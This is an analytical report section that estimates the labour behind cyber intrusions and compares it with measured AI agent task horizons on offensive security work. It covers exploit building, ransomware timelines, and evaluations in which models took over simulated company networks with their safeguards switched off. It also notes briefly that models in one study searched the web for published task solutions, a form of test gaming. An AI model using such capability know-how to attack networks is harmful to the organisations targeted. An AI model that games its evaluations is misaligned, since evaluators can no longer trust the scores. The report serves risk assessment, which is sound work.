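The best data on human exploit developers are old, covering 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study of these exploits by the US research organisation RAND, found a median of 22 days from the discovery of a flaw to a working exploit. The study lists the dates of discovery and development among its records, so the 22 days are elapsed time. One developer working ordinary hours throughout would have put in about 125 hours, but the real labour time could be lower or higher.

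The figures for finding flaws are even rougher. Epoch AI quotes Palo Alto Networks as saying that in under three weeks, frontier AI models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It's unclear whether that means a year of one tester's work or a whole team's. The figure also can't be converted to task length because it doesn't include the hours per flaw.

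### What AI agents can find and exploit

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether AI agents could build exploits without human help. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes how he gave agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents faced six scenarios with different protections and goals, and an automatic test checked whether each exploit worked.

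Each agent had ten runs, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Together the agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most of the challenges took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and cost about $50, or $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

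The three hours are the agent's running time, so they don't give a task horizon. They also aren't directly comparable with RAND's 22 days, because the targets are different. QuickJS has at most a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan's agents got past its protections through known gaps. Human exploit developers normally rely on such gaps too, so this doesn't make the exploits unrealistic. But the experiment doesn't show how much work attacking a major browser would take.

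The hours and costs above cover only the exploits, not the work of finding the QuickJS flaw, which an agent based on Opus 4.5 had done earlier. Heelan expects the number of tokens an attacker can afford to matter more than the number of hackers they employ, at least for work that an agent can do offline and check automatically. Work inside a victim's network is different because a single mistake can end the attempt.

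Later models are better at building exploits. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, was modestly better than Mythos Preview.

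Most of these benchmarks measure exploit building. ExploitGym, for example, gives the model descriptions of 898 real flaws to exploit, so the model doesn't have to find them. The benchmarks also record success rates, and being seven months ahead of a trend can't be converted into hours of expert work.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws reported by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and the extra searching this funded may have increased the count. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

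The case of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, supports that view. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But curl is unusually well checked, so there may have been little left to find.

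A model that is better at building exploits can still save work on discovery, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real and spares people hours of checking. Both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare noted how few false alarms Mythos Preview raised. Having few false alarms may matter more to attackers and defenders than having a longer list of suspected flaws.

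### Record patching without a matching rise in exploitation

On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match this rise in discovery, but Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months.

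Figures from earlier in the year show the same gap. VulnCheck recorded 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more newly exploited ones. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) found a 49% rise in published flaws over the year and a 13% rise in known exploited ones. Attackers don't seem to favor flaws found with AI. Garrity traced 1,061 such flaws and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws.

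Some of the gap may close with time. In the first half of 2026, 30% of newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, so many flaws published in 2026 may not be exploited until 2027 or later. Attackers may also have little need for new flaws while old ones still work. The National Cyber Security Centre says even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws that victims could have patched.

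The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. VulnCheck counts each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. If AI helped criminals attack many more companies through the same flaws, neither that count nor the time-to-exploit would change.

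## How can an intrusion's calendar time be turned into a task length?

Incident responders publish how long intrusions last but seldom how many hours the intruders worked. To compare an intrusion with a task horizon, one has to estimate the labour time from the elapsed time. A simple formula is

L = T × a × n + P

where L is the labour time, T is the elapsed time since first access, a is the share of that time in which an operator is actually working, and n is the number of operators. P is the labour that went into preparation before anyone entered the network, such as stealing a login or building an exploit.

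Suppose two operators carry out a 100-hour intrusion and each is active for a tenth of that time. They work 100 × 0.1 × 2 = 20 hours inside the network. If they also spend 15 hours preparing, the total is 35 hours.

Published reports usually give T and sometimes contain hints about n. They contain little about a or P, which account for most of the uncertainty.

### How much the active share matters

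Applied to the median dwell times that Kutscher gives for all cases and for espionage, the formula produces these figures for one operator, without preparation:

| Elapsed time | Active share | Labour in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (336 hours) | 2% | 6.7 hours |
| 14 days (336 hours) | 5% | 16.8 hours |
| 14 days (336 hours) | 10% | 33.6 hours |
| 122 days (2,928 hours) | 1% | 29 hours |
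| 122 days (2,928 hours) | 5% | 146 hours |

All of these shares are assumptions, and an error in the share produces a proportional error in the labour estimate. For the 14-day median, a fivefold error is the difference between less than one working day of labour and more than four.

A normal working week puts a rough ceiling on the active share. Someone who works full time on a single victim is active for 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24%. An operator who divides those hours evenly among five victims gives each about 5% of the week, and one with a dozen gives each 2%. For a spy who stays 122 days, an active share of 1% is less than two hours a week and 5% is about one working day a week, and both seem plausible.

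If defenders interrupt an attack on day 14, the formula gives only the work done by then, which may be much less than the whole attack needed. Cases in which the attackers reached their goal are better for estimating task length.

The calendar time of a long intrusion tends to overstate the work because it includes waiting for a quiet weekend, for a buyer or, in a spy's case, for a reason to come back. The average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days, or 9,432 hours. One person working on it full time would have put in more than 2,200 hours. If someone was actively working for only 1% of the 9,432 hours, the task took about 94 hours.

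Short clocks understate the work. In a 22-second hand-off, nearly all of it is in P.

How to count P depends on whether we are estimating the cost of an attack or the length of the task. Suppose a criminal spends 500 hours writing malware and uses it on 100 victims. For cost, it makes sense to count five hours per victim. For task length, all 500 hours count, because someone has to do them before the first attack, and an agent that can only manage five-hour tasks may never finish the malware. But an agent that rents the malware from another criminal skips those 500 hours. A task length for an intrusion therefore means little without a statement of what the attacker starts with.

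### A ransomware case, session by session

Some published cases contain enough detail to try the formula. The DFIR Report is a group of analysts who reconstruct intrusions from logs. The DFIR Report's *Cat's Got Your Files* (2025) follows an intruder who broke into a company in March 2025 and encrypted its servers with ransomware called Lynx. The intrusion took just under 178 hours, spread over nine calendar days, but the intruder was at work in only four main sessions:

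| Session | Start | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First access | Reached the server that manages the company's accounts, created new accounts, browsed shared files |
| 2 | About six days after first access | Scanned the network again, copied files from two file servers and uploaded them |
| 3 | About nine hours after session 2 | Looked over account servers, virtual-machine servers and network equipment |
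| 4 | About 24 hours after session 3 | Deleted backup jobs, ran the ransomware on backup and file servers |

There were also a few brief logins on the second day, probably to test the new accounts. The DFIR Report puts the second session on day six and the third on day eight, which is impossible if only nine hours separated them. The second session was probably on day seven, but the date doesn't affect the amount of labour.

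The case report gives the order of the sessions and the gaps between them, but not how long each lasted. If each lasted one to three hours, the intruder worked for 4 to 12 hours, or 2% to 7% of the elapsed time. At two hours per session, the active share is 4.5% and the formula gives 178 × 0.045 × 1 = 8 hours. Six-hour sessions would total 24 hours, or 13% of the elapsed time, which seems high for the work described.

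Setting n to 1 is reasonable because the same computer name appeared throughout, though two people could have shared it. The work also looks manual. The intruder typed out the ransomware command on each server, changing the order of its parts almost every time and once leaving something out, whereas a script would have been more consistent.

The eight hours exclude the work of getting valid logins, which may have been the hardest part. The intruder arrived with two working logins, one with administrator rights over the whole network, and reached the account server within ten minutes. According to The DFIR Report, the logins probably came from an access broker, a criminal who sells ways into networks. Stealing the administrator's password may have taken an hour or weeks, and the 178 hours don't include that time either.

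### Why longer intrusions have lower active shares

Very fast attacks put a cap on the labour, because one operator can't work for more than three hours in a three-hour intrusion, though several working at once could put in more between them. The DFIR Report's *Ryuk Speed Run, 2 Hours to Ransom* (2020) describes a two-hour Ryuk ransomware attack, and its *Buzzing on Christmas Eve* (2024) describes a three-hour attack from December 2022. According to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *A ransomware speed record*, the fastest attack that the security company Barracuda saw in 2025 took three hours from first compromise to full encryption. These cases drew attention because they were fast, so they show the low end of the work an attack can take rather than the usual amount.

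In ordinary cases, more of the calendar time may be waiting. Huntress' *For Ransomware, Time (to Ransom) is Money* gives an average time to ransom of almost 17 hours, with attackers taking 18 actions on average. If each action takes five to 30 minutes, which is a guess, the work takes 1.5 to nine hours. SecurityWeek reports that in another Ryuk attack, which took 29 hours, the malware was inactive for roughly a day. That leaves about five hours for everything else.

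| Case | Elapsed time | Estimated labour of one operator | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryuk, fast case | 2 hours | At most 2 hours | At most 100% |
| Huntress average | 17 hours | 1.5–9 hours | 9–53% |
| Ryuk, slower case | 29 hours | About 5 hours or less | About 17% or less |
| Lynx | 178 hours | 4–12 hours | 2–7% |

The elapsed times in the table differ by a factor of almost 90, while the estimated labour differs by much less. The rows come from different years and groups, and the labour column is partly guesswork. But if the pattern holds, a ransomware attack takes several hours of work inside the network whether it lasts an afternoon or a week, and most of the extra time is idle. Applying the 4.5% from the Lynx case to an intrusion of several months would then overestimate the labour. For Nevada's 102 days it would give 110 hours, and the true figure could easily be a quarter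 of that.

Changes in elapsed time are just as hard to interpret. The average time to ransom rose from 17 to 20 hours in 2025, and Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) attributes the rise to a deliberate choice by attackers. The task got longer if they spent the extra three hours stealing data before the encryption, but not if they spent them waiting.

### How long professional testers take

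Companies hire people to break into their networks legally, and those people record their hours. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals test a large university's computer science networks, which contain about 8,000 machines. They gave each tester a student-level account and asked them to work for at least ten hours. Each tester found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access.

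Ten hours therefore seems to be enough for a skilled tester to take over some machine in a large network. Taking over one machine is less than a full attack, since the testers had agreed not to do damage and didn't have to steal anything or disable the backups.

The experiment also shows why the active share is hard to measure. The researchers recorded the testers' screens and counted someone as active if they had typed within a three-minute window. Active time varied widely and did not correlate with success. Some testers started a scan, left it running and came back for the results. The hours in between could count as work or not, depending on the definition, and the same problem would arise with a criminal's logs.

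For longer jobs there are interviews. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, asked 12 security professionals, mostly in Central Europe, about the tests they carry out. An internal network test starts from the assumption that an attacker is already inside and usually aims for administrator rights over the whole network. In a red-team exercise, hired attackers pursue a specific goal, such as a particular server, while trying not to alert the defenders. The interviewees gave team sizes and effort in days, which convert as follows with eight-hour days:

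| Type of test | Team | Effort | Hours, if the days are a team total | Hours, if each tester works all the days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal network test | 1–2 people | 7–10 days | 56–80 | 56–160 |
| Red-team exercise | 3–4 people | 30 days or more | 240 or more | 720–960 or more |

Happe and Cito don't state which reading is right, and for red teams the two readings differ by a factor of three or four.

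Internal network tests resemble ransomware attacks, but their hours are probably too high an estimate for one. Even 56 hours is seven times the estimate for the Lynx case. Testers take longer because they keep looking for further ways in until the agreed time runs out, and two interviewees said they often have administrator rights after the first phase. The Lynx intruder needed only one way in and already had the password. Red-team hours may be a better guide to an attack on a well-defended company, where the attacker also has to stay unnoticed.

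A criminal's hours also differ from the hours in a task horizon, which METR bases on the times of people who are new to each task. A ransomware operator may repeat much the same routine with every victim. If a practised criminal takes eight hours, a skilled newcomer might take 16 or more, and a horizon should be compared with the newcomer's time. Nobody seems to have measured this difference for intrusions.

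### The longest dependent stretch

Suppose a campaign takes 150 hours of labour. An agent with a 150-hour horizon could be expected to complete it about half the time. But if the campaign consists of 50 three-hour jobs, with notes passed from one to the next, an agent with a much shorter horizon might complete it one job at a time. Total labour is therefore an upper bound on the horizon the campaign requires.

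The lower bound on the horizon needed is the longest dependent stretch, the longest part of the job that can't be split into shorter jobs without losing context it needs. Suppose 30 of the 150 hours go into working out how the victim's systems fit together, and nobody could take over halfway without starting again. The horizon needed is then between 30 and 150 hours, depending on how well the rest can be split.

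Criminal groups already split intrusions between them, which is some evidence that splitting is easy. The share of ransomware intrusions that began from another group's foothold doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Kutscher. The second group can start without having seen the first group's work, so a working connection and a few notes probably give it the context it needs.

The Lynx intruder seems to have split the work too. The intruder rescanned the network on every return, and on day eight looked up the names of the virtual-machine servers again, after first doing so in the first session. This repetition suggests that the intruder carried little context from one session to the next. The new accounts and stolen passwords still worked after a six-day break, and no one had to remember how they had been obtained. For this attack, the longest stretch of dependent work may be a single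 session of one to three hours.

AI agents can work in a similar way. Lin and colleagues built an agent system called ARTEMIS that divides long work into sessions. At the end of each session, ARTEMIS writes a summary of its progress, clears the model's working memory and resumes from the summary. Running on OpenAI's GPT-5, it outscored half of the ten professionals at the university, while the same model in a simpler setup scored lower than all of them. On a set of short hacking exercises, the two setups were about equally good, with success rates of 48.6% and 45.9%. The advantage appeared only in the long job, as one would expect if the summaries let a model complete a long job as a series of short ones.

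ARTEMIS also writes tailored instructions for its helper agents and checks their findings, so the notes may explain only part of its performance. The experiment is also a fairly weak test of splitting, because the score adds up separate flaws, many of which a tester can find without knowing about the others, while an intrusion requires completing a chain of steps that depend on earlier ones.

Happe and Cito found that adding people to a human red team's operation already under way is a poor way to speed it up, because the newcomers don't know the target as well as the existing members do. The team builds a map of the company as it works and compares that map with its imagined route to the goal. An AI agent can read long notes much faster than a new colleague can, but this only helps if the notes contain the details that turn out to matter.

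Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* objects more generally that real tasks come bundled together and are hard to separate, whereas the tasks in METR's study tend to be self-contained. An agent that can do each of the 50 short jobs in a larger task may also not know that those are the jobs to do, and working that out may require understanding the whole task.

Mistakes are another difficulty because they add up over a long chain of jobs. Suppose the 150 hours consist of 75 two-hour jobs, and an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. If a single failure ended the campaign, the chance of completing it would be 0.8^75, or about one in 18 million. If the agent can notice failures and retry with the same chance of success, it will almost certainly finish, after about 94 attempts in total. Real agents fall between these two cases because they fail at some jobs every time.

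An attacker can't simply retry after being detected. If each of the 75 jobs carries a 2% risk of being caught, the chance of finishing is 0.98^75, or 22%. To finish half the time, the attacker has to keep the risk below 1% per job. With ten jobs, a 2% risk leaves an 82% chance of finishing. Long campaigns therefore require much more caution per job than short ones, and an agent's success rate on isolated tasks doesn't measure caution.

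This suggests that splitting works much better for some intrusions than for others. On a small network that nobody watches, an agent that forgets what it learned can scan again with little risk. In a company with a good security team, each repeated scan is another chance to get caught. A better defence probably increases the context an attacker has to retain, and so lengthens the longest dependent stretch.

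### How much labour states can spend

State operations are harder to estimate from cases, since most of them never become public. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, about protecting the files that contain a trained AI model, instead ranks attackers by the resources behind an operation. It defines five operational capacity levels, which RAND repeats in a later report on protecting AI research insights. The last column below converts them into hours:

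| Level | People | Time | Budget | Labour at full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 24–40 hours |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 120–240 hours |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 5,000–10,000 hours |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 | A year | $10 million | 200,000 hours |
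| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 4 million hours or more |

The conversion uses 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years. It counts "several" days as three to five, "several" weeks or months as three to six, and "years" as at least two. RAND describes operations at each level as less capable than or comparable to these teams, so the hours are upper bounds. OC3 also includes employees who abuse their access, and they may need far less time than an outside group.

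The budgets provide a rough check on the table's labour figures. For an OC4 operation, ten million dollars spread over 200,000 hours is $50 an hour, a little below the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester. If the budget has to cover pay, the operation could hardly buy more labour than the table shows.

The figures are much larger than what the formula gives for work inside a victim's network. Five operators who are each active 5% of the time for 122 days work about 730 hours in total, and the OC4 ceiling is more than 250 times that. The difference probably comes partly from preparation and partly from work other than hacking, since RAND's teams include people who recruit human sources and carry out physical operations. An AI agent confined to computers couldn't do those jobs, however long its task horizon.

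Even 200,000 hours leaves out the work of building the infrastructure an OC4 team starts with. RAND calls this infrastructure vast, and it includes the ability to intercept communications. States build such capabilities once and use them many times, so RAND warns that one more attack costs them much less than the full cost of developing it. Leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A group with AI agents but no such infrastructure would have to build it, buy it or do without.

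Task horizons become hard to apply at this scale. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. If an AI had a three-year horizon, it wouldn't be clear whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback an employee gets from a manager. A year's work by 100 people is even less like the tasks METR uses.

### Estimated bands

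Earlier attempts to map intrusion timelines to AI task horizons don't convert calendar time into task length. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, measured horizons on tasks of up to 25 hours but didn't connect them to intrusions. In a later note, Peters asked what it would take for AI to carry out intrusion chains of an hour or a day, but didn't answer the question.

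*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts attackers by how long they pursue a harmful goal, including preparation. It has separate tiers for less than a day and for one to seven days in case AI shortens attacks. These tiers measure elapsed time, so comparing them with a task horizon would still require the share of that time spent on active work and the number of operators. The tiers also rely on proxy data collected for other purposes.

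The bands below are estimates that combine the evidence in this section. They assume that the attacker can buy or rent ordinary criminal tools. The first two also assume that the attacker has a working login.

One step after access is something like reaching a second machine. The Lynx intruder did it in ten minutes with an administrator's password, and criminals take 29 minutes on average. A skilled newcomer without that password might need a couple of hours. Splitting such a short job saves little time, so the stretch of steps that depend on one another is about as long as the whole job.

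For ransomware on a small network, the range is from the two-hour Ryuk attack to somewhat more than the Lynx case with six-hour sessions. The dependent stretch is roughly one session, which some AI agents can handle, judging by their measured horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured a 3.1-hour horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which rose to 10.5 hours with a larger token budget.

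The range for a hardened firm comes from the red-team hours under both readings. The OC3 ceiling is five to ten times higher, but few targets would be worth that much effort. The dependent stretch is little more than a guess that someone has to explore for between one long day and a full week before they can write a map others could use.

For a state campaign, the low end of the range is the work a small team does inside the network plus some preparation, and the high end is the OC4 ceiling. If the campaign needs a new exploit, building it is probably one stretch of work in which each step depends on the one before. A human exploit developer would need roughly 125 hours, which falls within this range.

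| Band | Labour | Longest dependent stretch | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step after access | 10 minutes to 2 hours | 10 minutes to 2 hours | Moderate |
| Ransomware on a small network | 2–30 hours | 1–4 hours | Low to moderate |
| Compromise of a hardened firm | 240–1,000 hours | 10–40 hours | Low |
| State campaign | 1,000–200,000 hours | 40–500 hours | Very low |

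## How long are the offensive tasks that AI agents can complete?

In early 2026, the best AI agents succeeded half the time on offensive cybersecurity tasks that take experts about three hours. A few months later, two newer models could solve nearly all test tasks that take experts eight to twelve hours. In November, another model took over a hardened simulated company network in all 12 runs. The studies used different tasks, success rates and token budgets, so their results don't form a single trend.

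### From six minutes to three hours

In June 2025, Peters estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. On METR's software tasks, the best horizon at the time was about an hour.

The six-minute figure was probably too low. Peters gave each agent one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. That isn't many for a task that takes a person hours. Also, the human times for the hardest tasks came from elite competition teams. If such a team takes one hour on a task that would take an ordinary professional three, it counts as a one-hour task, and an agent gets less credit for solving it.

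Other problems pushed the result up. Many of the tasks came from public collections, so the models had probably seen some of the solutions in training. Peters also repeatedly caught models searching the web for published solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini came out slightly ahead of its larger o3 model, which Peters attributes to noise.

Peters then looked for better measurements of how long tasks take humans. In the grant report *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Peters says the grant led to the nonprofit Lyptus Research, whose study used ten security professionals. The study covered 291 tasks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both reached a task length of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. Lyptus estimates that the task length AI agents can handle has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every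 5.7 months since 2024.

The increase from six minutes to three hours is thirtyfold, or almost five doublings, but the models in the two studies came out only about ten months apart. At Lyptus' recent pace, the horizon would double a little under two times in ten months. Projecting back from three hours at that pace, the models Peters tested would have a horizon of nearly an hour, about nine times the published figure. Most of the apparent jump therefore seems to come from differences between the studies' tasks, timings and limits.

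The token budget matters as much as the model. With five times the tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent pace Lyptus measured. An attacker can use more tokens than the evaluator did, so a horizon measured on a small budget is closer to a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve.

### Two models outran AISI's trend

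AISI reports 80% horizons, which it estimated in November 2025 were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software results.

AISI's level also roughly agrees with Lyptus'. With a steepness of 1, Lyptus' 50% horizon of 3.1 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 46 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about four months earlier, so at Lyptus' pace its 80% horizon would be just under half an hour. AISI measured 16 minutes. This gap of less than a factor of two is small, given that the two suites come from different teams and most of the AISI times are estimated.

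By spring 2026, models were solving tasks of 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task, well before AISI's trend predicted a 12-hour horizon. The horizon was 16 minutes when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so reaching 12 hours required a 45-fold increase, or 5.5 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would have taken 26 months, until late 2027. At the earlier rate of eight months, it would have taken until 2029.

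This comparison is slightly biased against the trend, because solving six long tasks doesn't establish an 80% horizon of 12 hours. A better comparison is with the success rates implied by the trend for those tasks. On the trend, the 80% horizon would have grown from 16 minutes to about 40 minutes by April 2026. If the steepness is 1, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours, and a model on the trend would have solved 12-hour tasks about 18% of the time and eight-hour tasks about 25% of the time.

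Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the 2.5-million-token limit. The trend was far too slow by this test as well.

The starting point may explain a small part of the forecast's error. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes on METR's tasks. If the same is true of AISI's tasks, going from 16 to 30 minutes took almost no improvement, and Sonnet 4.5 needed only 4.6 doublings' worth of improvement to reach 12-hour tasks. The forecast date would then move from late 2027 to summer 2027, which is still more than a year late.

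Two models at the top of a test are not enough evidence to replace the old trend with a line through the new results. That line would mean 5.5 doublings in six or seven months, or about one every five weeks. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Forecasts for software were also too low. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon on METR's tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally but considers the January forecasts much too conservative.

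### How wrong the long horizons could be

AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human timings for them. Six tasks are a small sample of what an attacker might have to do in a working day, and another six could be much harder or much easier for AI. Near-perfect scores also show only that the horizon is long. This suite has no tasks of 20 or 50 hours, so AISI can't tell how quickly Mythos Preview's success rate would fall at those lengths.

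The best evidence on how much poor human timings matter comes from METR's software data. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. If the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than usual by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

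Doubling times are stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task really takes twice as long as recorded, both 16 minutes and 12 hours double, and there are still 5.5 doublings between them. An error that affects only the long tasks changes that distance. If AISI's 12-hour tasks really take 5.2 hours (12 divided by 2.3), they are 4.3 doublings, or 20 months, from 16 minutes. The trend would then have predicted such tasks for spring 2027, still about a year after models solved them.

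Bad timings therefore can't save the trend, but they greatly affect what the horizon means for real attacks. The stretches assumed above for a hardened firm run from 10 to 40 hours, so an agent that can work through 12 hours of dependent steps could cover some of them, while an agent limited to 5.2 hours could cover none.

However, AISI's results understate what the models can do, because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens and uses simple agent software. When it removes the limit, the models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times that limit, and expects that results would keep improving with more.

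METR's task suite has a similar ceiling. In January, METR (2026) wrote that even its updated suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's result for an early version of Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, near the top of what the suite can measure. The chart that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed ends in May with that model.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. It presents new evidence on public models, mainly to judge how much AI speeds up AI research. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those that require judgment.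 When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Much of an intrusion is easy to check. For example, a stolen password either works or doesn't. Other parts call for judgment, such as deciding which of a company's files are worth money or whether a silent security team has noticed the intrusion. An agent gets little or no feedback on these judgments until it is too late, so time horizons measured on automatically scored tasks may overstate how well agents would handle them.

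### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether an agent can carry out many steps in sequence. AISI doesn't calculate horizons from its ranges, because it had only two when it did the horizon work. But it estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete one of them, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that ends in full control of a small company network.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck.

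A small improvement per step has a large effect over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a 30% completion rate would imply a 3.7% chance of failure at each step, and a 60% rate would imply 1.6%. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can often retry, so these figures are rough. But they help explain how a model can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly without a dramatic change in its ability at any one step.

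The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, and got stuck in the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial ones. The later version finished it in three of ten attempts.

Both networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and little defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

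AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research divisions, and its internal traffic is encrypted or signed. It also has software that monitors each computer for attacks and a dedicated machine for administrators. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

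Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrator control of the research division. They got no other guidance. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give the results for three OpenAI models:

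| Model | Solved | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

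Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they show that the model can reliably solve that network but are weaker evidence of how often it would solve others built to the same standard.

The range was also easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over machines on the outer edge of the network, which may have removed the first stage of the attack. The models still had to get from those services to the research division without an account, so the mistake probably doesn't explain the whole result. But it makes Zero Energy weak evidence of the models' ability to break into a network from outside.

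The software on each computer reacted automatically, but the network also had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or disconnect machines. A company with a security team might have stopped a 15-hour attack long before it finished.

One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, so their software was at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. That is plausible, since organisations take a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, but a company that patches within days would have been a harder target.

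In other respects, it's hard to say whether a real network would be easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, so the models never had to deal with the cloud services that most companies use to manage logins. But it had no real employees to fool and no forgotten old systems, which often have known flaws. The goal was also narrow, since the models didn't have to find valuable files, copy them out or damage anything.

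AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that its results don't reflect public use, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Safeguards offer less protection once anyone can download and modify similar models. AISI found that on 70 of its narrow tasks, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months. If a lag of four to six months also applied to whole networks, which is far from certain, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy by spring 2027.

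AISI also says the result could be too low, because better agent software, a larger budget or a person steering the model might have improved it.

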